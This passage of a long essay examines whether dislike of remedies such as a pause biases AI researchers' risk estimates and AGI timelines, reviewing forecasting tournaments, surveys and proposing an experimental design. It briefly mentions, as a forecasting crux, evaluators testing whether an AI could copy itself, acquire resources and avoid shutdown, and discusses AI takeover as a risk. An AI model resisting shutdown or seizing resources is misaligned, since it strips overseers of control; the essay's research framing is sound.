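Even if knowledge explains some of the disagreement, people partly choose what to know. Suppose three researchers each start with a risk estimate of 5%, and there are four good papers to read. Two should each double a reader's estimate of the odds of catastrophe, and two should each halve it. The researcher who reads all four ends up at 5%. The one who hates the idea of a pause and keeps putting off the alarming papers ends up at 1.3%, and the one who reads only the alarming papers ends up at 17%. All three judged every paper they read fairly. An ideal reasoner would allow for the unread papers, but few people keep track of what they have avoided.

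Nobody seems to have studied whether AI researchers do this. The nearest evidence is Stoetzer and Zimmermann's climate experiment, in which people with a small financial reason to doubt the science were no more likely to choose the slanted video. The causation behind Field's correlation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

A simple test would let researchers choose which papers to read, with titles randomly assigned to mention either a pause or more safety research, so that the evidence inside was equally good. If opponents of a pause skipped the papers with "pause" in the title and other researchers didn't, the opponents' ignorance would be partly motivated. To find out whether disliking a remedy also affects the judgement of people who know the arguments, the experimenter would have to give everyone the same arguments,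 vary only the proposed remedy, and check that they understood what they read. If ignorance was the whole explanation, their answers should then no longer depend on the remedy.

### Eight weeks of argument

The best evidence that informed people can still disagree comes from a project the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the project recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were specialists.

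Over eight weeks the participants debated in an online forum and held regular one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% over the project, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

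The debate contributed little even to that small convergence. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said the reason was how governments and the public had reacted to new AI systems. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown now seemed more likely. These three had come to expect a remedy, rather than changing their minds about the technology.

This is a serious problem for the idea that scepticism comes mainly from ignorance. The sceptics had read the case for concern and could state it well, yet remained sceptical. But the institute had chosen people who disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already kept their estimates below 1% through an earlier tournament on the same subject, so they were unusually unlikely to revise them. Scholars in adversarial collaborations are often slow to change their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration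 from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported some change in belief, 24% reported none, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

### The assumptions that divided them

Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the groups disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everybody, and how well society would respond.

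Events before 2030 were unlikely to settle the disagreement. One of the best tests the participants found was whether independent evaluators would discover that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would have narrowed the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

These forecasts reflected broader differences in outlook. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as it was for large mammals on most continents when humans arrived.

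*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, likewise finds that the two sides differ mostly over causes and forecasts, and less over moral values. This finding doesn't rule out solution aversion, because someone whose real objection is to a pause would also argue about causes and forecasts.

The sceptics' circumstances are better evidence against solution aversion. Most were generalist forecasters, who would presumably lose little from a pause in AI development, yet their estimates were less than a hundredth of the worried group's. Several regarded their own numbers as alarming. One wrote that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. People who would support strong measures at 1% have no need to understate the risk to avoid such measures.

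The worried group's motives are more open to suspicion, since many of its members worked on AI safety and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended some of them. But any solution attraction would have had to persist through eight weeks of objections from capable opponents, and nobody in the group raised their estimate. The superforecasters may also have had a motive, since a person known for careful predictions based on past events could find it embarrassing to predict the end of the world.

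The institute mentions motivated reasoning as a possible reason so little changed. Its summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, also suggests that personality may play a part. The sceptics spent more time on each question and met more deadlines, which suggests they were more conscientious, and some early readers guessed that the worried group was more open to new experiences. Neither trait has an obvious connection with a remedy for AI risk.

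Motive could still shape a researcher's outlook if people adopt whatever rules of evidence give the answer they want. Comparing the researcher's judgements on other subjects would help test this. Someone who distrusts long theoretical arguments should also distrust them about nuclear war or economic growth, even when the conclusion is welcome. If the distrust appears only when an argument supports a pause in AI development, and fades when the same argument supports more safety research, solution aversion is the better explanation.

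### Sceptics who changed their forecasts

Later work by the institute suggests that superforecasters respond to evidence, even if debate doesn't change their views much. The institute has surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters repeatedly since the summer of 2025. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how large an effect they expected AI to have on society by 2040, on a ten-point scale. Over nine months the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which closed about half of the gap. However, these forecasts cover only the size of AI's effect, not whether it will be good or bad.

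Superforecasters also don't dismiss AI's dangers in general. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that their median estimate of the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% among the experts. The sceptics of 2023 had said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory. People protecting a conclusion would probably find fault with the demonstrations too.

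The same survey shows how much disagreement about risk could come from disagreement about the pace of progress. The median expert put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Leaving aside the scenario in between, someone who accepts both figures should put the overall risk at 2.8% if they think rapid progress is 10% likely, and at 9.2% if they think it is 90% likely.

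Track records don't yet show whose outlook is better. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters and specialists on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups were equally accurate, and both had underestimated progress in AI.

### Who joins which field

People who think AI could kill everyone are more likely than others to make a career of preventing it. In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers at a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25%, the mean was 34%, and none was below 5%. The general sample of AI researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% on a similar question.

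Selection alone could account for nearly all of that difference. If the 53% of AI Impacts' respondents who put the risk below 10% averaged 3%, the other 47% must have averaged about 31%, because 0.53 × 3% + 0.47 × 31% is roughly 16.2%. A field that recruited at random from that 47% would average about 31% before the job had changed anyone's mind, which is close to the summit's 34%. The summit drew on a still narrower group, because the organisers chose whom to invite and the published figures include only people who agreed to share their answers. The comparison is rough, because opinion in the wider field has probably moved since 2023.

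The attendees leaned slightly towards spending less of the field's resources on the danger of AI systems seizing power, and only 15% chose technical safety research as one of up to three areas that most needed more resources. This suggests that fondness for their own remedy did not inflate their risk estimates, since people fond of a remedy might be expected to want more money for it. The evidence is weak, because they may have thought those areas were already well funded, and many wanted more spent on advocacy and policy, which are also remedies.

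Experts seem to sort themselves by their views on AI less strongly when choosing an employer than when choosing to work on safety. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked 339 experts to forecast AI's abilities and adoption, and found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, policy experts and people working in industry. The forecasts didn't cover extinction, so the result doesn't show whether a stake in AI affects risk estimates. But it makes it less likely that industry mostly attracts people with unusual expectations of progress.

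Selection and motive can also work together. A student might choose safety research because the work is interesting and the people are friendly, and only later come to believe that the danger is large. Another might be worried when they join an AI company, then worry less as their shares gain value. A survey taken at a single time can't distinguish these people from colleagues who already held their current opinions when they joined.

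Comparing the people a company hires with applicants who narrowly miss a place could test whether selection explains the disagreement. Suppose a company hires the top 50 candidates and rejects the next 50, and both groups put the risk at 12% when they apply. If those hired say 9% two years later while those rejected still say 12%, selection can't explain the gap, but those hired might have learned something reassuring on the job. Solution aversion would be the better explanation if the gap grew when questions mentioned a pause and shrank when they mentioned safety research, since what people learned at work would be the same in both cases.

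### How much is left

On present evidence, solution aversion is far too weak to explain the widest disagreements. The largest plausible effect of reading about an unwelcome remedy is to multiply a reader's estimated odds of catastrophe by about 0.72. Getting from the worried group's 20% to the sceptics' 0.12% would take about sixteen such reductions. Even a bias as large as the gap between American toxicologists in industry and those in universities would lower 20% only to about 7%.

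Solution aversion may more easily explain smaller differences, because experts are unsure of their own forecasts. Across the panel's questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation to individual experts' uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between them. Uncertainty about extinction is probably at least as great. A researcher who finds anything from 2% to 15% believable can honestly report 3% or 12%, and dislike of a pause may be enough to make them choose the lower figure.

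## Whether timelines shift with what they would demand

Someone who hates the idea of a pause can justify opposing it by believing either that AI is safe or that dangerous AI is decades away. There is little reason to stop training models this year to prevent a catastrophe in 2090. A later date also leaves time for safety research and ordinary lawmaking, which makes harsher measures less urgent. Solution aversion should therefore lead people who oppose a pause to expect dangerous AI later.

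Forecasters themselves often link dates to remedies. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if so, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier AI development. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. A researcher who would lose a lot of money in a pause has a motive to look for mistakes in both forecasts.

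People who oppose a pause may have less motive to shift their timelines than their risk estimates, because the case for a pause depends on AI being both near and dangerous. An executive can predict superintelligence by 2028 and still oppose a pause by insisting that the technology will be safe.

Other people gain from a near date. A company can sell its shares for more if investors expect AI to do most office work in three years instead of thirty. The Economist, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suspects that some of the grandest claims are made with "at least one eye on marketing". Campaigners for a pause also get more attention if the danger seems close. A researcher who owns shares in their company can gain or lose from a near date, since it raises the shares' value unless it leads to a pause. The theory makes no clear prediction about such a person unless we know which outcome they have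 in mind.

People's views on remedies can also be linked to their timelines without any bias. Someone who expects a slowdown will reasonably forecast later dates, just as someone who expects a pause will reasonably give a lower estimate of risk. If the people who oppose a slowdown are also the ones who most expect it, they will give later dates for this reason.

### Forecasts in 2026

Three sets of forecasts from 2026 show how widely opinion varies. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and superforecasters a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) between 20 April and 11 May. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) later compared the expectations of Anthropic's staff with those of US adults. The AI Futures Project published its forecasts last, on 10 November.

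| Forecasters | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's experts | AGI: AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median year 2050 |
| Institute's superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median year 2047 |
| AI Futures Project | AI researchers so good that a company would choose them over the world's best human team working without AI | Likely in 2027 |
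| AI Futures Project | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Anthropic staff | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% expect it by 2030 |
| US adults | The same | 39% expect it by 2030 |

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039. Multiplying by the roughly 80% chance that AGI does arrive this century gives an overall chance of about 20%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057, halfway between the experts' 50% date of 2050 and their 75% date of 2065.

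Different definitions explain some of the spread, because automating AI research is a much narrower achievement than automating every office job. But they can't explain why the AI Futures Project sees at least a 35% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, while the institute's experts see about a 20% chance that AI will beat good professionals by 2039.

Half a year of new evidence separates the two forecasts. Lifland and colleagues say the biggest reason for their change was a report in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. They calculated that AI's own contribution had sped progress up by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this by November below 4%. Their forecasts also assume no substantial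 deliberate slowdown, so expecting one can't be an innocent reason for longer timelines. The institute doesn't mention such an assumption in its description of its AGI question.

Anthropic's staff have more to lose from a pause than almost anyone, yet they expect faster progress than the public does. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, reports that the 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults surveyed saw AI's present abilities in much the same way, so the two groups differ mainly about the future.

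This is the opposite of what solution aversion predicts, and it could reflect attraction to a date that makes the company valuable. But there are other explanations, since people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and those who work there see that progress up close. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% say it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Over half of the staff also expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. That prospect is unwelcome for someone who lives on a salary, although owning shares would offset some of the loss.

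### A 69-year difference from wording

AI Impacts' 2023 survey shows why dates from different sources should be compared cautiously. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and that group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

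Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job. Yet in all three surveys from 2016 to 2023, the forecast for occupations was more than 60 years later than the forecast for tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Before the occupations question, respondents gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case may have led them to give a later date for all occupations. Only respondents to the tasks question were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so people answering about occupations could also allow for wars or a long pause.

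The form of the answer also affected the estimates. The combined estimate of the time until machines had a 50% chance of doing every task was 17 years when respondents named the number of years, but 34 years when they gave probabilities for fixed years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the published dates also depend on how analysts choose to fit a curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves.

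Solution aversion would have a much smaller effect, if it works on dates as it may work on the public's other beliefs. The largest plausible effect of reading about an unwelcome remedy is to multiply the odds by 0.72. If this happened to the odds an expert gives for every year in the panel's AGI forecast, the 50% point would move from 2050 to about 2055, where the old forecast stood at 58%. A five-year shift would matter to a government planning a law, but it would be too small to detect by comparing two surveys with different wording. A test therefore has to compare people who answered the same question.

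### Forecasts that have come due

Some forecasts about AI can now be checked against what happened, though estimates of the chance of human extinction cannot yet be. If dislike of the remedies for AI risk makes people expect slow progress, they should have predicted slower progress than occurred, and those with the most to lose from those remedies should have made the largest errors.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives detailed results from the 2022 tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters. Four of the questions with known answers were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and when it would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts assigned a probability of 24.6% to the actual outcomes, and the superforecasters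 9.7%.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. In 2024, machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also cost more than either group expected. So the forecasters didn't expect slow progress in everything. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both subjects, so their forecasts were more accurate for AI but less accurate for green technology.

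The institute's later panel has also underestimated AI. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter on the post noted that this was 5 problems out of 15, so a little luck could change the score a lot, but the forecast was still far too low.

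The errors extend beyond test scores. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. Their combined figure had reached $100 billion by July. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher thought AI would not solve a maths problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the prize problems, with a computer-checked proof. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

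Some of these examples exaggerate the bias, because in 2026 a forecast of 2054 can be shown to be too late but can't yet be shown to be right. Bold predictions have the reverse problem, since their dates can pass long before anyone can show that a later forecast was wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among the first five prominent predictions it settled, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fairest evidence comes from questions about a fixed year, such as the programming score for 2026, and those forecasts were also mostly too low.

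### Who made the largest errors

Todd, who sits on the institute's panel and admits his own forecasts were too slow, says that over the past 18 months superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and AI experts somewhat less. He says company leaders expected progress slightly too soon, since what they promised in six months tended to take between six and 18. An error of up to a year is small in absolute terms but large relative to a six-month forecast.

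This ranking is nearly the reverse of what solution aversion predicts. Company leaders have the most to lose from a pause and leaned towards early dates, while superforecasters, who presumably have little to lose, leaned furthest towards late ones. Biosecurity experts wouldn't lose much from a pause either. Yet in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), most of them expected AI to cross an important threshold no earlier than 2030, although it had already done so in early 2025.

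The ranking doesn't rule out solution aversion, because the people with the largest stakes also tend to know the most about AI. They might have been even more accurate without their dislike of a pause. But solution aversion could explain only a little of the error. If it had multiplied the tournament experts' odds by 0.72, their average probability for what happened would have been 31% without it, rather than 24.6%.

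Some recent forecasts differ in the direction the theory predicts. On the spring 2026 panel, the median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Superforecasters also gave a slightly earlier date for AGI. However, the experts include economists and policy researchers with no AI shares, and the institute had earlier found no systematic differences between these researchers' forecasts and those of people in industry.

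People who want strong remedies have made the opposite error. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. With more data, they raised this estimate to about 75% in July. The gap could reflect solution attraction, but the scenario described the course they thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. Some of its numbers were also too low. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Todd puts Anthropic's figure at about $65 billion.

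Forecasters' dates have also moved in ways their interests can't easily explain. Among the named forecasters tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026*, only Todd moved to an earlier date in 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. These people's views on a pause presumably changed much less than their dates did, so most of the movement probably came from new evidence. A steady bias could still make all of someone's dates too late by the same few years.

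### The missing breakdown

We can't infer that dislike of remedies caused an error that nearly everyone makes. Todd gives two ordinary reasons for his own mistakes, and both could also mislead someone who badly wants a pause. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to see that on a steady trend a test score can go from 10% to 20% as easily as from 2% to 4%.

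Knowing who was most accurate overall doesn't help either. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risk. Accuracy scores don't distinguish forecasts that were too fast from those that were too slow. These scores also included questions about hydrogen and nuclear weapons.

Testing for solution aversion would require knowing whether each person's forecasts were too early or too late, and what that person thought of the remedies before the outcomes were known. The forecasts would also have to cover both alarming and harmless abilities. In 2023, for example, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to fine-tune a language model by itself, a step towards AI that improves itself, and when it would write a Top 40 pop song. Suppose researchers who dislike a slowdown turn out to have predicted the fine-tuning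 three years too late and the song one year too late, while everyone else was one year too late on both. A general expectation of slow progress would not easily explain the extra two years.

Nobody appears to have published such a breakdown, so timelines give the fourth premise no direct support. The known errors count against a large effect, because the groups with the least to lose often forecast the slowest progress. AI Impacts' 2023 data would allow a first attempt at the breakdown, since the survey also covered how fast respondents wanted AI to progress. Each task drew only about 250 forecasts, so an analyst would have to combine many tasks. Wanting faster progress is also an imperfect sign of disliking a pause, because someone who expects AI to take a century may just be impatient.

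## How to detect the effect and reduce it in surveys

An experiment could show whether a disliked remedy changes what AI researchers believe, which existing surveys and track records can't do. It would have two sessions about a month apart, to give participants time to forget most of the first.

In the first session, researchers rate several remedies, including a pause, licensing, liability, limits on computing power and more safety research. It isn't enough to ask whether they support a pause, since people who think AI is safe may say no for that reason alone. A better question leaves safety out:

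> Suppose a two-year pause in training more powerful AI models made no difference to safety. How good or bad would its other effects be for you, your field and society?

Researchers who rate a pause "very bad" dislike the pause itself. The experimenter should ask about each remedy in several ways, because wording may affect the answers. Hendrix describes five differently worded national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

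The experimenter then ranks the researchers by how much they dislike the pause and splits them at the median into opponents and supporters. Some of the "opponents" may only be lukewarm about a pause, since more than half of the researchers in the survey Sandle reported favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

In the second session, everyone reads the same page of evidence about AI risk, including the best sceptical arguments. A computer then randomly gives each person one of three texts. The first proposes a pause, the second proposes public money for safety research, and the third is about something unrelated, such as the history of chess programs. The third group, which Campbell and Kay did not include, shows what people say when nobody has mentioned a remedy.

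The pause text could draw on real proposals. *Pacing the Frontier*, for example, argues that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks. But the text should leave out who signed the letter, because a warning from AI company employees is itself evidence of danger. It should also tell readers that a computer picked the proposal from a list, so they don't treat it as a clue to the author's politics.

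Everyone then answers the same question:

> Suppose every government keeps its current AI laws whatever happens. What is the probability that AI will cause human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of human power, before 2100?

Afterwards, participants say what their text proposed, how much they trusted it and what they think the study was about. It would also help to run a small trial in which people think aloud as they answer, as AI Impacts does when it tests its questions. This would show which remedies people think of when the text mentions none.

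The table gives invented results for four possible explanations. Each figure is the percentage of a group who put the risk at 10% or more.

| Explanation | Opponents, no remedy | Opponents, pause | Supporters, no remedy | Supporters, pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The remedy has no effect | 35 | 35 | 65 | 65 |
| Solution aversion | 35 | 25 | 65 | 65 |
| Solution attraction | 35 | 35 | 65 | 75 |
| A drastic remedy makes the danger seem greater | 35 | 45 | 65 | 75 |

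Opponents give lower estimates than supporters in every row, including the first, where the remedy has no effect. An ordinary survey would show that gap but not its cause. Aversion and attraction both widen the gap from 30 points to 40, so to tell them apart, the experimenter also has to compare each group with its own members who read about no remedy. If opponents of a pause also lower their estimates after reading the safety research text, they are probably reacting to being lobbied and not to the pause.

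### How many experts it would take

The number of participants depends on how small an effect the experimenter wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people. About half of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave an extinction risk of at least 10%, so the shares should be near one half. For 45% against 55%, the formula gives 389 people per group, or about 780 in total. A 5-point difference takes about 3,100 people, because halving the difference quadruples the number.

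Those figures are for comparing the pause text with the unrelated text. Detecting a difference of the same size between the text's effect on opponents and its effect on supporters takes four times as many people, or 3,100 for a 10-point difference and about 12,500 for a 5-point difference.

In the solution aversion row, reading about the pause lowers the opponents' figure by 10 points and does not change the supporters' figure. The average therefore falls by 5 points and the interaction is 10 points, so 3,100 people are enough to detect either. Adding the group that reads about safety research brings the total to about 4,700.

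A survey of 4,700 people would be very large by the standards of the field. Grace and colleagues had 2,778 respondents in 2023. The 2024 survey, described in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was smaller, and the team at University College London analysed 4,260 responses. At the 2023 response rate of 15%, the survey would need about 31,000 invitations, and paying each respondent $50 would cost $235,000. If a fifth of respondents didn't return for the second session, the first would need nearly 5,900 people to keep 4,700 in the second.

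Detecting a 5-point interaction with all three texts would take about 18,800 people, or 125,000 invitations, more than the 99,516 that the London team sent. The experimenter can reduce the number of people needed in two ways. Analysing the full estimates, not just whether they reach 10%, reduces it by about 36% if the log odds of the estimates follow a bell curve. Asking for a risk estimate in the first session and measuring how far each person moves from it reduces the number by another 64% if the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8.

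Together these reductions would bring 18,800 down to about 4,300. However, people who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which would hide the effect. To avoid this, the first session could instead ask about a related outcome, such as a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity.

Even this design would probably miss an effect of the most likely size. The best guess for the public was 2 to 4 points, and detecting a 3-point interaction would still take about 12,000 people. The experiment could therefore rule out a large bias among experts but not a small one. The study should be run as a registered report.

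AI Impacts is well placed to run this experiment because its respondents already receive randomly chosen versions of many questions. Random assignment keeps the comparison between texts fair even if the respondents are unusual, although the effect may be larger or smaller among researchers who didn't take part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about the field, while other critics suspect they attract too many who are worried. AI Impacts has suggested paying some people much more than $50, which would show whether reluctant respondents answer differently.

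### Fixing the policy in the question

Survey organisers can improve their questions without waiting for the experiment. The easiest problem to fix is that respondents have to guess what governments will do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that risk estimates are highly sensitive to assumptions about how institutions respond. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes the Harvard question, which uses the word "unimpeded" without specifying which obstacles to ignore.

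Asking for the risk if there is a pause, and again if there isn't, can mislead, as Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reciprocal Scoring*. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a forecaster might have expected governments to require masks mainly where deaths were soaring. She could then have predicted more deaths with a mask rule than without one, even while believing that masks save lives.

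The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will prove hard to control. If it does, she puts the risk at 40% without a pause and 10% with one, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that governments will notice the problem and impose a pause. If AI proves easy to control, she puts the risk at 2% without a pause and 1% with one, and the chance of a pause at 10%.

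She should answer 8.0% when asked for the risk if there is a pause and 5.3% if there isn't, since a pause would suggest that AI had proved hard to control. The pause appears to increase the risk, although she thinks it would help whether or not AI proves hard to control.

Karger and colleagues solve this by having forecasters assume that a policy takes effect immediately, with everything else unchanged. The researcher then answers 3.7% with a pause (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1%) and 13.4% without one (0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 2%). The experiment's question therefore includes the phrases "starting tomorrow" and "whatever happens". With a looser condition, such as "if governments never impose a pause", the researcher would answer 5.3% instead of 13.4%, a much larger error than solution aversion is likely to cause.

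A conditional estimate removes disagreement about politics, but someone who hates the idea of a pause may still judge the evidence unfairly. The condition should describe present laws without naming the remedy, since even the words "no pause" could remind people of what they dislike.

### Putting risk before remedies

If AI Impacts moved its extinction question from the end of the survey to the beginning, respondents would estimate the risk before any remedy was suggested in the survey. The instructions could say, "Please give your risk estimates first. Questions about policy follow, and you will not be able to go back."

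No study has tested whether AI experts answer differently when risk questions come before policy questions rather than after. The best evidence comes from Little and Nunnari's experiment on ballot propositions, in which having to argue for one side affected people more if they knew their side before they read the information. Respondents should therefore give their risk estimates before being asked to defend a policy. A survey could also put the risk questions first for a random half of respondents. Any systematic difference between the halves would show how much question order affects the answers.

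Changing the order of questions can't undo the influence of what people read before a survey. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covers the February 2026 summit, and one commenter on it complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they shared certain views, and that the reading list contained memos urging the field to prioritise AI takeovers. If so, the answers partly reflect the reading list, and organisers should at least publish what respondents received.

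A survey can go further by using separate panels, one that estimates the risk and never discusses policy, and a second that takes those estimates as given and judges the remedies. The first panel's members can still think of a pause on their own, but they don't have to reconcile their estimates with a public position on it. Nobody can then compare one person's views on risk and remedy, so this arrangement is better suited to informing policy than to studying bias.

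### Naming the outcome and the mechanism

AI Impacts admits that it isn't entirely clear what respondents have in mind when they estimate the chance of "extremely bad outcomes". Some wrote in dangers other than extinction. Grace and colleagues also acknowledge that when respondents rate how much concern a scenario deserves, a high rating could mean that the scenario is likely or that it would be disastrous.

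Vague wording leaves room for bias. An opponent of a pause can decide that "severe disempowerment" means something close to slavery, and a supporter can decide that it covers heavy dependence on machines. Each then gives an honest number for a different event. A stricter question would be:

> What is the probability that, before 2100, AI systems that their operators cannot shut down will kill more than 90% of the people then alive?

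This would partly meet Tim van Erven's complaint to Scientific American that the 2023 survey was vague. But in 2023 the version of the extinction question that named a cause drew slightly higher answers than the plain one, perhaps because a specific story is easier to imagine. Long lists of mechanisms can also inflate the total. Someone who puts the overall risk at 5% might give 3% to each of five routes to disaster, which adds up to 15% if the routes don't overlap. The survey should show respondents both their overall estimate and the sum of the separate ones, and let them decide which to change.

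The answer format also needs testing, because examples of rare events and the "1 in X" form greatly lowered lay people's estimates. AI Impacts doubts that researchers who write 5% mean a tiny number, because someone who believes 0.0001% would more naturally write 0% or 1%. Researchers who had thought more about AI risk also gave higher estimates, whereas one might expect practice with rare events to lower them. Giving each format to a random half of respondents would show how much the format matters for experts.

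### Anonymity and disclosure

Anonymity helps when people believe one number and report another. A survey could promise, "We will store your answers without your name, and your employer will never see them." The list experiments on climate opinion suggest that some people hide unpopular views, but such experiments are much less precise than direct questions. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of one in the number of statements they agree with, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, compared with about 2 if all 2,000 answer a direct question. Anonymity also doesn't reduce sincere bias, since a researcher who has convinced herself that the risk is 1% will write 1% in private too.

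Disclosure also lets analysts compare people who have a stake with people who don't. A survey can measure this by asking, "If the value of all AI companies halved, roughly what share of your household's wealth would you lose?" An employer's name is too crude a measure. The answers could be none, less than 5%, 5–25% and more than 25%. In an ordinary survey, the question should come last so that it doesn't remind people of their shares before they estimate the risk.

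The toxicologists' answers varied with their employers, which is a good reason to ask respondents about their employers and financial interests. There is less reason to think that disclosing an interest makes anyone's judgement fairer. Disclosure can also threaten anonymity, since colleagues might recognise the only respondent with a large holding of OpenAI shares. Organisers could avoid this by publishing results only for groups of 20 or more.

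### Making opponents explain themselves

Structured exchange between opponents sounds like an obvious cure, but eight weeks of it hardly changed anyone's estimate in 2023. It is more useful for finding out what an estimate depends on. Each participant could receive this request:

> Write the strongest case against your estimate, in terms that people who disagree with you would accept. What could you learn in the next two years that would halve or double your estimate?

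If experts wrote down the reasons for their risk estimates, others could check the argument instead of guessing at the motive. The reasons might also reveal solution aversion. For example, "A pause would hand the lead to China" is a reason to oppose a pause, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe. A moderator could return any estimate that rests on such a reason and ask the expert to make a new one without it. No one has tested whether this changes the estimates.

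### Paying for honesty

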